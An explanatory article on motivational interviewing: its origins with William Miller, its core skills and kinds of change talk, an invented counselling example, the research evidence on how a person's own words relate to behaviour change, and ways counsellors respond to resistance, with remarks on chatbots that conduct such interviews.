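# Motivational interviewing by chatbot as a way to change desires while respecting autonomy

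## What motivational interviewing is and the problem it was made for

Motivational interviewing (MI) is a counselling method that strengthens a person's motivation to change by drawing out and exploring their own reasons for it. It began in the early 1980s as a way of talking with problem drinkers. Doctors, dentists, probation officers, teachers and sports coaches have since taken it up, and researchers have run more than 2,000 controlled trials that involve it. Chatbots now conduct versions of the interview too. Some are rule-based, selecting replies that people wrote in advance. Others are generative, using a large language model (a program trained on enormous amounts of text) to write each reply. Both kinds are appealing because, if the reasons for change come from the user, a program might help someone want less of something without overriding their choice.

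Many people who smoke, drink heavily or spend too much already know the reasons to stop. Lundahl and Burke (2025), in *Understanding and Applying Motivational Interviewing for Psychological Problems*, express this difficulty as performance = knowledge × motivation. Because the two terms multiply, a person with no motivation does nothing, however much they know. The formula is a teaching device and nobody has measured its terms, but it shows why counsellors might expect little from handing out another leaflet.

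Trying to supply the missing motivation from outside tends to backfire. Lundahl and Burke suggest a demonstration in which you hold your palm against a partner's and push gently. Most of the time, the partner pushes back. They also describe a common training exercise in which one trainee plays a client who wants to change something, while another listens kindly for a few minutes, then turns judgmental and starts to persuade. Most of the "clients" report afterwards that they felt defensive, some with a racing heart, although they knew it was a role play. These are trainers' observations. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking*, Miller, Benefield and Tonigan (1993) randomly assigned 42 problem drinkers to three groups, one of which received counselling in a directive, confrontational style. Miller (2023), in *The evolution of motivational interviewing*,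 counts this trial among the experimental evidence that a counsellor's responses affect how much clients argue for and against changing.

The pushing back comes from ambivalence, which means wanting and not wanting a change at the same time. An ambivalent person who hears someone else argue one side tends to argue the other. Counsellors call the specific change they steer the conversation towards, such as smoking less, the target behaviour. Change talk is anything the person says in favour of the change, and sustain talk is anything they say in favour of staying as they are. Both can appear in one sentence, as when a drinker in Lundahl and Burke's example says that part of her wants to slow down because drinking is causing her problems (change talk), and that another part really likes how it makes her feel (sustain talk). Miller treats the ratio of the two as a working measure of ambivalence.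 The measure is incomplete because ambivalence also shows in feelings, body language and silence, as Forsberg, Forsberg and Miller (2025) point out in *What's wrong with motivational interviewing?* A text chatbot has little besides the person's words from which to judge ambivalence.

### Miller, Rogers and the first description

William Miller trained as a clinical psychologist at the University of Oregon in the 1970s, in a department so committed to behaviour therapy that it distrusted even cognitive therapy. One year, none of the behaviourists wanted to teach the course on how to talk with clients, so the department borrowed a counselling psychologist, Susan Gilmore. She taught it in the tradition of Carl Rogers, the founder of client-centred therapy, who wanted therapists to understand their clients accurately, regard them warmly and without conditions, and be genuine.

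At the University of New Mexico, Miller then ran trials of behaviour therapy for people with alcohol problems. In one trial, three supervisors rated nine therapists on how closely they followed the behavioural procedures and on their empathy, meaning how accurately they understood their clients. The empathy ratings correlated at 0.82 with clients' drinking outcomes six months later. Differences in empathy therefore accounted for about two thirds of the variation in outcomes, while the different behavioural procedures worked equally well. The sample of therapists was very small, and the correlation doesn't rule out that clients with better prospects made their therapists more empathic. Still, the association lasted for two years, and it led Miller to focus on the conversation itself.

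In 1982 Miller spent a sabbatical at the Hjellestad Clinic near Bergen, in Norway. The therapists there role-played their most difficult clients and kept interrupting to ask why he had asked a particular question, or why he had reflected back one remark rather than another. Answering them made him aware of rules he had been following without noticing. He wrote the rules up as an informal discussion paper and sent it to a few colleagues, one of whom edited the journal *Behavioural Psychotherapy* and wanted to print it. Miller protested that he had no data, but the editor persisted, and *Motivational Interviewing with Problem Drinkers* came out in 1983.

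In that article, Miller described motivation as something that arises between two people, whereas others had seen it as a trait that the drinker has or lacks. He played down diagnostic labels and left the responsibility for change with the drinker. He took the idea of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs, from social psychology. The counsellor was to bring out this discomfort by presenting the drinking alongside its harms. This approach went against the confrontational style that many addiction counsellors then favoured. Miller next tried it on people who had not asked for treatment. He advertised a free "drinker's check-up" for anyone who wondered whether alcohol might be harming them, used tests sensitive to early damage, and gave people their results in the new style. They cut their drinking significantly compared with people randomly assigned to a waiting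 list.

Miller kept Rogers's listening and acceptance but gave the conversation a goal. The commentary *Motivational Interviewing* (2012), written for researchers in nutrition and physical activity, describes MI as more goal-driven and directional than classic Rogerian therapy, because the counsellor has an outcome in mind, such as quitting smoking or taking a medicine as prescribed. Clients come up with the reasons for it themselves. The counsellor seldom tries to convince them of anything, but does guide them towards thinking and talking about certain matters. This guidance exposes the method to the charge of manipulation. Some practitioners declare their bias and add that the decision belongs to the client.

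A counsellor should not prefer one answer when a woman is choosing between two operations for breast cancer or deciding whether to have a genetic test. Some theorists hold that a conversation about such a choice is not MI, because the counsellor has no particular outcome to guide her towards. They would call it counselling with neutrality, which means helping someone decide while deliberately favouring neither option. The commentary leaves room for another view, that a well-informed decision can itself be the goal.

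### Attitudes, tasks and skills

Stephen Rollnick, a South African psychologist who had been teaching the method in Britain, met Miller in Sydney in 1989, and the two wrote the first textbook together. In *The Mind and Heart When Helping*, the opening chapter of its fourth edition, Miller and Rollnick (2023) define MI as "a particular way of talking with people about change and growth", whose purpose is to strengthen "their own motivation and commitment". That definition alone would cover a good talk with a friend, but they narrow it by describing how the counsellor should behave. They place the method between directing and following, and compare the counsellor to a guide hired by a traveller abroad, who neither decides what the traveller will see nor just trails behind.

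They ask four attitudes of the counsellor, which they call the spirit of MI.

- **Partnership** means treating clients as the experts on themselves. A counsellor would ask a smoker what happened the last time she tried to quit before suggesting anything.
- **Acceptance** means withholding judgement, which is different from agreeing. A man who says that he likes drinking alone should hear neither approval nor alarm.
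- **Compassion**, in their usage, is a commitment to put the client's welfare first, whatever the counsellor happens to feel. Someone who steered patients into a programme in order to fill its places would fail on this count, however warm the manner.
- **Empowerment** means looking for what the client already has and supporting the client's right to choose. A counsellor might ask a gambler how he once managed a month without betting.

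Miller and Rollnick offer some early evidence for the last of these. In their first studies, people who had got over their reluctance often changed without further professional help.

Miller and Rollnick at first taught techniques, and added the attitudes after they were dismayed to see trainees using the techniques as if to trick clients into changing. "The words were there, but the music was wrong," Miller writes. Yet he and Rollnick do not require beginners to have the right attitude, because in their experience beginners acquire it by practising the skills. Teachers of human counsellors could therefore leave open whether the attitude adds anything to the right words. That question is harder to put off with a chatbot, which can produce the words but may not have the attitude.

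A session has four tasks, and Lundahl and Burke attach a question to each. Engaging builds the relationship ("Shall we walk together?"). Focusing settles on a target behaviour ("What should the focus be?"). Evoking means asking and listening in ways that lead the person to voice their own reasons for change ("Why would change be important to you?"). Planning covers the practical steps ("How might you make these changes?"). The order is loose, and a counsellor may have to go back to engaging halfway through planning. Good therapists of most schools build a relationship and agree with the client on goals and methods, so evoking is what MI adds.

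Four basic skills serve all the tasks. Trainers know them by the acronym OARS.

| Skill | What the counsellor does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | Asks something that "yes" or "no" will not answer | "What would be different about your evenings if you drank less?" |
| Affirmation | Names an effort or a strength | "You came back after a hard week. You don't give up easily." |
| Reflection | Gives back what the person said | "The hangovers are wearing you out." |
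| Summary | Gathers several of the person's remarks | "A drink helps you unwind, and you're tired of losing your Sundays." |

Reflections take the most practice. A simple reflection restates what the client said, and a complex one adds a guess at what the client meant. Lundahl and Burke imagine a client on a court-ordered programme who doubts that he can do everything the court wants. "You are unsure if you can get everything done" is a simple reflection. "You feel overwhelmed by all that is being asked of you" is complex, because it names a feeling he had not mentioned. In their experience, a wrong guess does little harm if the counsellor has been listening sincerely, since the client corrects it and both understand more. Summaries give the counsellor a good deal of power, because the counsellor chooses which remarks to include and which to put last, and usually ends with change talk.

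### A definition that has kept moving

Some of this would be unfamiliar to a reader who learned the method from the first textbook. Miller says he and Rollnick have almost completely rewritten the book for each edition.

| Edition | Building blocks | Attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Five principles: express empathy, develop discrepancy, avoid argumentation, roll with resistance, support self-efficacy | Not yet described |
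| 2002 | Four principles, with avoiding argument now part of rolling with resistance | Collaboration, evocation, autonomy |
| 2013 | Four processes: engaging, focusing, evoking, planning | Partnership, acceptance, compassion, evocation |
| 2023 | The same four, now called tasks | Partnership, acceptance, compassion, empowerment |

The focus also widened, from preparing people for change in the first two editions to helping them change in the later ones, which covers far more of the process. After 2003 the authors paid much closer attention to clients' exact words, and in 2013 they took apart the concept of "resistance".

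Atkinson and Woods (2017), in *Establishing Theoretical Stability and Treatment Integrity for Motivational Interviewing*, argue that these changes put earlier findings in doubt. A trial from 1993 and one from 2013 may both report on "MI" even though their counsellors had learned different things. Most treatment manuals also mix MI with something else. Project MATCH, the largest randomised trial of talking treatments for alcohol problems, tested MI as part of motivational enhancement therapy, a four-session course that also gave drinkers feedback from their check-up, so its results cannot show what MI contributed alone. Nobody had published a manual for MI by itself until about 2023. Other critics have complained that many trial reports do not define the method. The 2,000 trials therefore cover a range of related kinds of conversation, and an average across them does not describe any particular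 kind.

Forsberg and colleagues reply from inside the field, since Miller is one of the three, but they concede a lot. They argue that some revisions followed from research, such as the attention to clients' words, which came after studies showed that those words predict later behaviour. They admit that nobody properly explained others, including the switch from principles to processes. In their view, two things have held the method together without a fixed definition: tools researchers built to measure fidelity (how closely a conversation follows the method) by coding what each side says, and a network of trainers who have shared materials and new findings since the 1990s. They compare MI to open-source software, which anyone may use and adapt, and accept that this lets anybody claim to practise it. They also grant that most trials made little or no use of the fidelity tools, and that it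 remains unclear how skilled a counsellor must be before clients benefit.

The most awkward evidence in their paper concerns the obvious remedy, standardisation. One pooled analysis of trials in health care found smaller effects in studies that measured fidelity to the method than in those that did not. Another found smaller effects where counsellors followed a manual. In one trial, Miller wrote the manual and personally trained and supervised the therapists, and the treatment had no effect on clients' outcomes. Forsberg and colleagues suspect that manuals and coding tools miss something that good counsellors do. Another explanation, less favourable to the method, is that teams who check fidelity also tend to run stricter trials, which give smaller and more accurate estimates. Which explanation is right matters for software, because a rule-based chatbot follows its manual in every conversation.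 If manuals leave out something that clients need, such a chatbot should do worse than a good counsellor. If stricter trials explain the smaller effects, the chatbot loses nothing by following a script, but the method is weaker than the looser trials suggested.

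## How the counsellor draws out a person's own reasons for change

Much of the skill of evoking is asking questions that people naturally answer with a reason to change. "What worries you about your drinking?" is one such open question. "Why do you drink so much?" is just as open, but most people would answer it by defending their drinking. When the client's reply includes change talk, the counsellor asks for an example or more detail to keep the client talking about change.

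If open questions bring out little, the counsellor can use a readiness ruler. The client rates, from 0 to 10, how important the change is, how confident she is of making it, and how ready she is. If she rates importance at 6, the counsellor asks, "Why a 6 and not a 2?", and to answer she has to explain why the change matters to her at all. Asking "Why not a 9?" would instead bring out reasons for not changing. Asking why her confidence isn't lower tends to bring out strengths and past successes. Rating importance and confidence separately helps because a smoker who sees no reason to quit needs a different conversation from one who has failed five times and expects to fail again. The follow-up question doesn't work when the client answers 0, because there is no lower number to ask about.

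The counsellor can also ask what life was like before the habit took hold, or what the next five years would look like with the habit and without it. The client then compares these with the present herself. The counsellor may also ask what she cares about most, and how the habit fits with that. Resnicow and McMaster, in the commentary *Motivational Interviewing*, describe this as exploring the discrepancy between a person's current behaviour and their broader goals and values. The client has to notice the gap herself, because a counsellor who pointed it out would be arguing for change.

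Clients usually say several things at once, and a counsellor cannot reflect them all. In MI the counsellor reflects change talk more often than the rest. Resnicow and colleagues describe an "action reflection", in which the counsellor picks up hints that the client is already moving towards a next step. Later the counsellor summarises the client's reasons, in what the Center for Care Innovations' *Glossary of MI Terms* calls a collecting summary, and often follows it with a key question. In *Use of the Dynamic Systems Development Method to Inform Technology-Assisted Motivational Interviewing*, Borsari, Delacruz and colleagues (2026) describe a chatbot they built for smokers, which includes the ruler and the key question "What do you think you'll decide to do?"

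### Seven kinds of change talk

Counsellors sort change talk into seven kinds and remember them by the acronym DARN-CAT. The examples here are what a smoker might say.

| Kind | What the person expresses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Desire | Wanting the change | "I'd love to be free of it." |
| Ability | Being able to make it | "I could probably skip the morning one." |
| Reasons | A particular argument for it | "I get out of breath on the stairs." |
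| Need | Urgency, with or without a reason | "I've got to stop." |
| Commitment | An intention or a promise | "I'm going to quit on Monday." |
| Activation | Leaning towards action, short of a promise | "I'm ready to try the patches." |
| Taking steps | Something already done | "I threw out the ashtrays yesterday." |

Resnicow and colleagues rank the list by strength, from desire as the weakest to taking steps as the strongest. Desire, ability, reasons and need are preparatory, since a person can have all four and still do nothing. A counsellor who hears only these keeps drawing out the client's motivation to change. Once the client starts talking about what she will do, the counsellor can move on to planning.

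### An invented example

Suppose a woman called Nadia buys clothes online every night and has got into debt. At the start of the session, she rates the importance of cutting down at 6 and her confidence that she can do it at 3.

The counsellor begins with an open question that leans towards change talk: "What, if anything, bothers you about the shopping?" Nadia says, "I owe four thousand pounds. But it's the only nice part of my evening." She has given a reason to change, followed immediately by sustain talk. The counsellor offers a complex reflection: "It cheers you up, and the debt is frightening." The counsellor is guessing that Nadia is afraid, since she hasn't said so, and mentions the debt last so that she is more likely to keep talking about it. Nadia then gives another reason to change: "I've stopped opening letters from the bank."

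The counsellor now uses the ruler, asking, "You gave importance a 6. Why a 6 and not a 2?" Nadia answers, "My daughter starts college next year. I need to have something put by." She has expressed a need and connected the shopping to something she values, before the counsellor has asked about values. The counsellor then invites her to talk about ability: "And confidence was a 3. Why not a 0?" Nadia remembers that she "bought nothing for the whole of March, after the bank blocked my card".

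The counsellor then gives a collecting summary that ends with a key question. "Shopping is the nicest part of your evening. You've also stopped opening the bank's letters, you want something put by for your daughter, and you got through March without buying anything. What do you think you'll do?" Nadia says, "I'll take my card details off my phone tonight." This is a commitment to a small act, and she will know tomorrow whether she has done it.

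Every reason in the conversation came from Nadia. The counsellor still strongly influenced the conversation by asking about a 2 instead of a 9, and by mentioning the pleasure of shopping only once in the summary, alongside three points that favour change. A real client would probably take longer and might never reach a commitment. If Nadia had said "I don't know" at the end, the counsellor would have gone back to evoking and left the plan for later.

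### Why a person's own words might matter

Miller and Rose (2009), in *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing*, propose a causal chain from a session like this one to a change in behaviour. Training makes counsellors more empathic and better at drawing out clients' own reasons for change. Their clients then voice more change talk and less resistance. The preparatory kinds of change talk build into commitment, and committed clients change what they do. Miller and Rose's technical hypothesis is that the counsellor's techniques work through what the client says. Their relational hypothesis adds that an empathic and accepting counsellor also helps clients change more directly, whatever they say.

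The chain does not explain why saying something should lead a person to do it. One explanation is cognitive dissonance, which Miller drew on in his first article: people who hear themselves argue for change become less comfortable with carrying on. He also linked the method to the psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, which holds that people often find out what they think as an onlooker would, by noticing what they say and do and in what circumstances. Nadia may not know how much she minds about her debt until she hears herself explain why it is a 6. The circumstances matter because an onlooker discounts anything a person says under pressure. If a judge or a nagging counsellor had got the same words out of her, she could have put them down to the pressure and learned nothing about herself. Self-perception theory therefore gives the counsellor a reason to hold back as well as a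 reason to ask questions. It also applies to people with no settled view, who have little to feel dissonance about but can still form a view by listening to themselves.

*From Persuasion to Partnership* (2026), a review of MI in veterinary practice, puts the idea very plainly when it says that "the client believes what they hear themselves speak". Miller and Rose are more doubtful. They point out that chanting "I will change" a hundred times seems unlikely to work. They think it plausible that talk of commitment is a sign of something that has already happened out of sight, such as a decision. They compare this to a couple's engagement, where the couple uses a ring and an announcement to tell others about a decision they have already made in private. On this view, people may also change without saying anything.

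A more deflating possibility is that the motivation clients bring with them produces both the talk and the change. In *Change Talk and Sustain Talk*, Miller attributes this view to a sceptic, who says, "Motivated clients get better, and unmotivated clients don't." If speech causes change, counsellors who draw out more change talk should get better results, other things being equal, whereas the extra talk should make no difference if it is only a sign of motivation.

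### From the counsellor's skill to the client's speech

Experiments show that counsellors influence what their clients say. Miller's 1993 trial randomly assigned clients to the MI style or the confrontational one, and the same counsellors used both. Miller and Rose report that the MI style drew out about twice as much change talk and halved the resistance. The counsellors' style caused that difference, but the trial does not show how much of it came from evoking and how much from the absence of confrontation.

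*Chasing change talk* (Glynn and Moyers, 2010) tested evoking more directly by having clinicians switch between two approaches within a session. They alternated between trying to evoke change talk about drinking and carrying out a functional analysis, which examines what sets off the drinking and what follows from it. Clients produced more change talk when clinicians were trying to evoke it. Because the study compared each client's responses under both approaches, differences in motivation between clients cannot explain the result. Patterson and Forgatch (1985) had seen a similar pattern in clients' resistance, which rose when therapists were directing and fell when they were reflecting.

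Miller's team also found that after a workshop, clinicians believed they had learned MI, but their practice changed too little to affect what their clients said. In a later trial, the team randomly assigned 140 clinicians to different kinds of training. Those who received coaching or feedback on recorded sessions became more skilled than those who had only the workshop, and their clients voiced more change talk and commitment.

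Other researchers have coded ordinary sessions remark by remark. Moyers and colleagues took 38 sessions from Project MATCH and found that change talk tended to follow MI-consistent remarks, such as open questions, affirmations and reflections, while sustain talk tended to follow MI-inconsistent ones, such as confrontation and unrequested advice. *The Technical Hypothesis of Motivational Interviewing* (Magill, Gaume and colleagues, 2014) pooled 12 similar studies with 1,004 clients in total, and *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) pooled 36 with 3,025 clients. The table gives their average correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

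| Relationship | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| More MI-consistent remarks, more change talk | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| More MI-consistent remarks, more sustain talk | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.40 |
| Larger share of MI-consistent remarks, larger share of change talk | Not tested | 0.11 |
| More change talk, better outcome | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.01 (not significant) |
| More sustain talk, worse outcome | 0.24 | 0.19 |
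| Balance of talk more in favour of change, better outcome | 0.12 | 0.16 |

Any one remark has a real but small influence on change talk. The correlation of 0.55 is high partly because longer sessions contain more remarks of every kind. When Magill and colleagues used shares of remarks instead of counts, it dropped to 0.11. Similarly, in the earlier analysis, studies that counted remarks over whole sessions gave an average correlation of 0.52 between MI-consistent remarks and change talk, while studies that looked at which remark followed which gave 0.09.

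MI-consistent remarks were also associated with more sustain talk, which the technical hypothesis did not predict. Session length explains some of this as well, but Magill and colleagues doubt that it explains all of it. A client who feels safe to talk will give reasons both for and against changing, as Nadia did in her first answer, so the counsellor's replies to sustain talk matter a good deal.

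### From the client's speech to later behaviour

Researchers had more trouble showing that change talk predicts a change in behaviour. In recordings from the 1993 trial, the clients who had resisted most drank most 6, 12 and 24 months later, but the amount of change talk did not predict drinking. Miller's team also found no relationship when they studied the first 20 minutes of sessions from a later trial with drug users. In the coding manual of CASAA, the addiction research centre at the University of New Mexico, the researchers concede that average levels of change talk "rather consistently failed to predict behavior change".

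Paul Amrhein, a psycholinguist, spent three years studying recordings from the drug trial. He and his colleagues published the results in 2003, and a later meta-analysis gives the sample as 84 clients. They rated the strength of each statement, rather than counting statements, and tracked the ratings through the session. The strength of desire, ability, reasons and need predicted the strength of commitment, but only commitment directly predicted drug use. How commitment changed during the session mattered more than its level. Clients whose commitment grew were more likely to be abstinent over the following year, but those who began with strong commitment were no more likely than others to change. What clients said near the end of the session best predicted the outcome.

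This was the trial for which Miller wrote the manual and in which the treatment had no overall effect. Amrhein's ratings suggest a reason. Among the 72 per cent of clients who did well, commitment to abstinence rose steadily, although some of them had begun the session strongly committed to continuing to use drugs. Among the others it rose at first, fell, rose again, and dropped to zero in the last tenth of the session. The two falls came where the manual required the therapist to present test results and, later, to ask for a plan. Miller and Rose conclude that therapists pressed on with clients who were not ready, and that this undermined the clients' commitment. If they are right, a chatbot that moves to planning after a fixed number of questions would make the same mistake. But they reached this explanation after seeing the results, and clients who were going to do badly might have wavered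 at these points with any therapist.

Later studies support Amrhein only in part. Hodgins and colleagues found that commitment predicted how much problem gamblers gambled a year later, while preparatory change talk did not. Aharonovich and colleagues found that commitment predicted drug-free urine samples among people in cognitive behaviour therapy, so the pattern is not limited to MI. But in a hospital emergency department, statements about ability predicted later drinking and commitment did not, and among homeless adolescents, statements about reasons predicted abstinence. The kinds of change talk at the strong end of the DARN-CAT scale are evidently not always the best predictors.

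In the two meta-analyses, the amount of change talk had no reliable relationship with outcomes. Clients who voiced more sustain talk did worse, and those whose talk leaned towards change did somewhat better. The correlation for this balance was 0.16 in the larger analysis, so it accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation in outcomes. Romano and Peters (2014), in *Understanding the process of motivational interviewing*, reviewed 37 studies without pooling them, but concluded that talk in favour of change was consistently related to good outcomes. They relied on results that researchers had chosen to report. Magill and colleagues obtained data directly from the researchers for 34 of their 36 samples, which guards against selective reporting, so their less encouraging figures deserve more weight.

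The chain may work better under some conditions than it does on average. In *Under what conditions?*, Gaume, Magill and colleagues (2013) coded 174 sessions with heavy-drinking Swiss men aged about 20 who had not asked for treatment. They tested whether the counsellor's skill affected drinking three months later by strengthening the client's change talk. They found this effect only when the counsellors were experienced and the clients' drinking problems were more severe.

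All of this evidence is correlational, and a client may argue for drinking because she has already decided to keep drinking. Moyers and colleagues partly addressed this problem using sessions from one Project MATCH site. They found that change talk and sustain talk each predicted later drinking, even after controlling for clients' initial drinking and readiness to change. This held in all three of the trial's therapies. But such controls help only to the extent that a readiness questionnaire captures what clients intend, so a stronger test has to vary the counselling itself.

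### Trials that took the techniques out

In *Dismantling Motivational Interviewing*, Morgenstern, Kuerbis and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 139 problem drinkers who wanted to drink less to full motivational interviewing (MI), a "spirit-only" version, or no therapy, and followed them for eight weeks. Both therapies had four sessions. The registration of an earlier pilot, listed by Veeva as *Project MOTION*, describes the spirit-only version. Therapists kept the warmth, open questions, simple reflections and emphasis on the client's own responsibility, but were not to focus on any particular behaviour or try to elicit change talk about drinking.

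Full MI drew out more change talk and stronger commitment, as the technical hypothesis predicts, but drinking fell equally in all three groups, from about 30 drinks a week to 25. Because the no-therapy group did as well as the others, the trial didn't support the relational hypothesis either. Magill and colleagues similarly found no significant relationship between empathy and outcomes across their studies, whereas Miller had once found a correlation of 0.82 among nine therapists. However, Magill and colleagues note that nearly all the therapists in their studies scored well on empathy, which leaves little variation to correlate with outcomes.

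*Testing the active ingredients of motivational interviewing to reduce alcohol use*, from the Recovery Research Institute, describes many of the dismantling trial's weaknesses. Everyone in the trial, including the no-therapy group, received brief advice and feedback on their drinking, which alone may have produced all of the improvement. The participants had volunteered because they wanted to drink less, so many may have had little ambivalence left to resolve. Therapists in the spirit-only group also scored higher on empathy, which could have made up for the missing techniques.

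The trial was also small for the effect in question. Suppose that speech causes change, that the effect is as large as the correlation of 0.16 suggests, and that full MI shifts the balance of talk by one standard deviation, a large shift. Drinking would then differ between the groups by about 0.16 standard deviations. A trial would need roughly 600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and this one had fewer than 50 in each. Its result is good evidence against a large effect of evoking change talk, but weak evidence for or against a small one.

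Two other trials compared MI with non-directive counselling. Sellman and colleagues reported in 2001 that motivational enhancement therapy reduced heavy drinking more than non-directive counselling did. That therapy includes feedback as well as drawing out the person's own reasons for change, so change talk may not explain the difference. Forsberg and colleagues describe the other trial, Morgenstern's pilot, as showing faster change with full MI, while the Recovery Research Institute describes it as showing no difference in drinking. These descriptions could both be true if the full MI group changed faster but the groups ended up drinking similar amounts.

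Another result from the 2017 trial bears on whether talk of commitment causes change or is only a sign of it. Participants rated by text message, from 0 to 8, how committed they were to not drinking heavily over the next day. For each extra point in their first-week ratings, they went on to drink about 4 per cent less. Commitment predicted change equally well in every group, including among people who had no counsellor to draw it out.

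## How the counsellor responds to resistance

Unlike Nadia, many clients argue with their counsellor. In the first two editions of their textbook, Miller and Rollnick called this resistance and advised counsellors to "roll with" it, which meant not pushing back. UNC School of Medicine's *Responding to Discord* (2025) describes this advice as reflecting what the client has said, perhaps asking an open question about it, and exploring the objection with the client.

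Counsellors still follow most of this advice, but Miller and Rollnick dropped the word "resistance" in 2013. Miller explains that it seemed to blame clients for not changing, as though they were obstructing the counsellor on purpose or had something wrong with them. The label is also hard to dispute. Lundahl and Burke recall that when Lundahl defended the findings in a report, a supervisor told him he was "being resistant". He stayed silent, which looked like admitting the charge, but disagreeing would have confirmed it.

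Theresa Moyers pointed out to Miller and Rollnick that most of what they called resistance was sustain talk. They named the rest discord, meaning friction between the client and the counsellor. "A drink helps me sleep" is sustain talk because it is about the change, whereas "You're not listening to me" is discord because it is about the relationship. Miller notes that discord often contains the word "you".

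A counsellor should expect sustain talk from someone who is ambivalent, and it shows what the person would lose by changing. Discord is a sign that the conversation has gone wrong. UNC School of Medicine compares it to fire, or at least smoke, in a relationship that involves both parties. SAMHSA's *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019), a guide from the US government's agency for addiction and mental health services, tells counsellors who notice discord to change direction or listen more carefully. Westra and Aviram, in *Core Skills in Motivational Interviewing*, still call both resistance, but they also separate opposition to change from opposition to the therapist, and make the therapist responsible for resolving the second.

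Either the client or the counsellor can show the first signs of discord. According to UNC School of Medicine's *Dealing with Discord* (2025), clients may interrupt, defend themselves or stop taking part, while counsellors may argue for change, offer solutions, get frustrated or lose concentration. A careless reply can turn sustain talk into discord within seconds. In an example from SAMHSA, a man who has been talking openly about his drinking says he doesn't think he is an alcoholic. The counsellor proposes a full assessment to find out whether he is, and the man replies that he didn't come for that and that counselling isn't going to help him.

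Some remarks express both doubt about a change and resentment at being told to make it. Lundahl and Burke imagine a client who is unsure about going to all the classes that the counsellor's agency requires. He may doubt that the classes are worth attending or resent being told to attend them, and the counsellor has to find out which.

### The urge to correct and the urge to push back

Miller and Rollnick (2013), in *Conversations about Change*, attribute much of the resistance to what they call the righting reflex, the helper's desire to fix what seems wrong with someone and set them on a better course. The motive is usually kind, but it leads the helper to argue for change, and an ambivalent person then argues back, typically starting with "Yes, but".

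In workshops around the world, Miller and Rollnick have run an exercise much like Lundahl and Burke's role play, using changes that participants really have been putting off. They estimate that perhaps one person in 20 finds the persuasion helpful. Most become defensive, and some decide they don't want the change after all. Miller thinks the same thing happened on a large scale in American addiction treatment, where confrontational counsellors provoked denial and then took it as proof that people with addictions were in denial.

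Ambivalence explains why a client has counter-arguments ready. Psychologists also explain resistance by reactance, the tendency to defend a freedom that feels threatened. In their latest edition, Miller and Rollnick describe it without using the term. They write that telling people they can't do something tends to make them want to reassert their freedom, while openly acknowledging that the choice is theirs often makes them less defensive. People can show reactance without doubting the change itself. A man who had already decided to skip the pub may go anyway because his wife forbade it. The two explanations suggest different remedies, since an ambivalent client needs the counsellor to hear the counter-arguments and a reactant one needs the counsellor to stop pressing.

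One result from Project MATCH fits the idea of reactance. The researchers predicted that angrier clients would do especially well with motivational enhancement therapy, which handled opposition more gently than the other two treatments, and they did. But this was one of 18 predictions about which clients would suit which treatment. Most failed, and seven results went in the opposite direction, so this one success is weak support for reactance.

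### The replies

Suppose Nadia says, "I can't give up the shopping. It's the only treat I get." The counsellor could reply in several ways, but an apology would make sense only if the counsellor had been pressing her.

| Reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Simple reflection | "You can't see yourself giving it up." |
| Amplified reflection | "There's nothing else at all that you enjoy." |
| Double-sided reflection | "It's your one treat, and you've stopped opening the bank's letters." |
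| Reframing | "You know that you need something to look forward to." |
| Shifting focus | "We can leave that for now. What are your evenings like?" |
| Apology | "I'm sorry, I've been pushing you." |
| Stating that the choice is hers | "Whether you carry on is up to you." |

A simple reflection shows Nadia that the counsellor has heard her. It also gives her nothing to argue with, and an ambivalent person who isn't opposed sometimes brings up the other side unprompted.

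An amplified reflection overstates her position so that she will correct it, perhaps by saying that she enjoys seeing her sister. SAMHSA warns against any hint of sarcasm, which is hard to avoid when exaggerating on purpose. In the guide's example of a similar technique, "agreement with a twist", a drinker says that drinking is part of who he is, and the counsellor tells him that he has to keep drinking whatever it does to his health. Many people would take that as a jibe. If the client agrees with the exaggeration, the counsellor has helped him argue against changing more strongly than he had on his own.

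Double-sided reflections carry less risk because both halves come from the client. SAMHSA advises joining the halves with "and" and putting the change talk second. Lundahl and Burke recommend the same order, though they offer it as clinical wisdom and cite no experiment.

Reframing keeps the facts and suggests another meaning for them. When a client complains that her husband nags her about drinking, SAMHSA's counsellor suggests that he does it because he cares. She might well hear this as taking his side. Westra and Aviram describe a reframing that stays on the client's side. A mother cannot stop worrying after her son hit his head while tobogganing, although he was not seriously hurt. The therapist, silently asking what the worry does for her, tells her that it shows how much she cares. The therapist then offers more reasons for the worry, saying that going over the accident might prevent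 another and that letting it go might feel reckless. Eventually the mother objects, "But then I think I pay the price, you know."

Miller would presumably be wary of exploring a client's reasons against change for long. He reports experiments in which going through the pros and cons of a change tended to weaken ambivalent people's commitment to it, and he concludes that counsellors should favour change talk. The mother's case is a single illustration, with identifying details altered, and it can't show that the longer route works. A counsellor could reconcile the two approaches by exploring the reasons against change only until the client begins to answer them, as the mother's therapist did.

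Shifting focus moves the conversation away from whatever is causing friction. When a client says, "you think I'm an alcoholic, don't you?", SAMHSA's counsellor replies that labels don't matter and the important thing is how best to help. An apology also addresses discord. UNC School of Medicine recommends apologising when the clinician has contributed to the problem, and adds that this models healthy communication for the client.

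Reflections also work for discord. UNC School of Medicine takes an example from Miller and Rollnick in which a client asks how old the counsellor is and how the counsellor could understand. The suggested reply is "You're wondering if I'll really be able to help you", which treats the challenge as a reasonable doubt, though most professionals would be tempted to mention their qualifications.

Telling clients that the choice is theirs should be the most direct way to calm reactance, but its effect depends heavily on what else the counsellor says. Lundahl and Burke give a good and a bad version for the client who is unsure about his classes. In the good one, the counsellor agrees that it is a lot to ask, says that many people feel overwhelmed by it, and adds, "I respect your right to choose." The bad one also mentions his freedom but uses it as a threat, with the counsellor telling him that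 it is his call whether he wants to mess up his life even more.

### Nadia a week later

Nadia took her card details off her phone, as she had said she would, but at the next session she admits that she put them back three days later: "By nine o'clock I'm worn out. I think I've earned it." This is sustain talk, because she is giving a reason to carry on and has no complaint about the counsellor.

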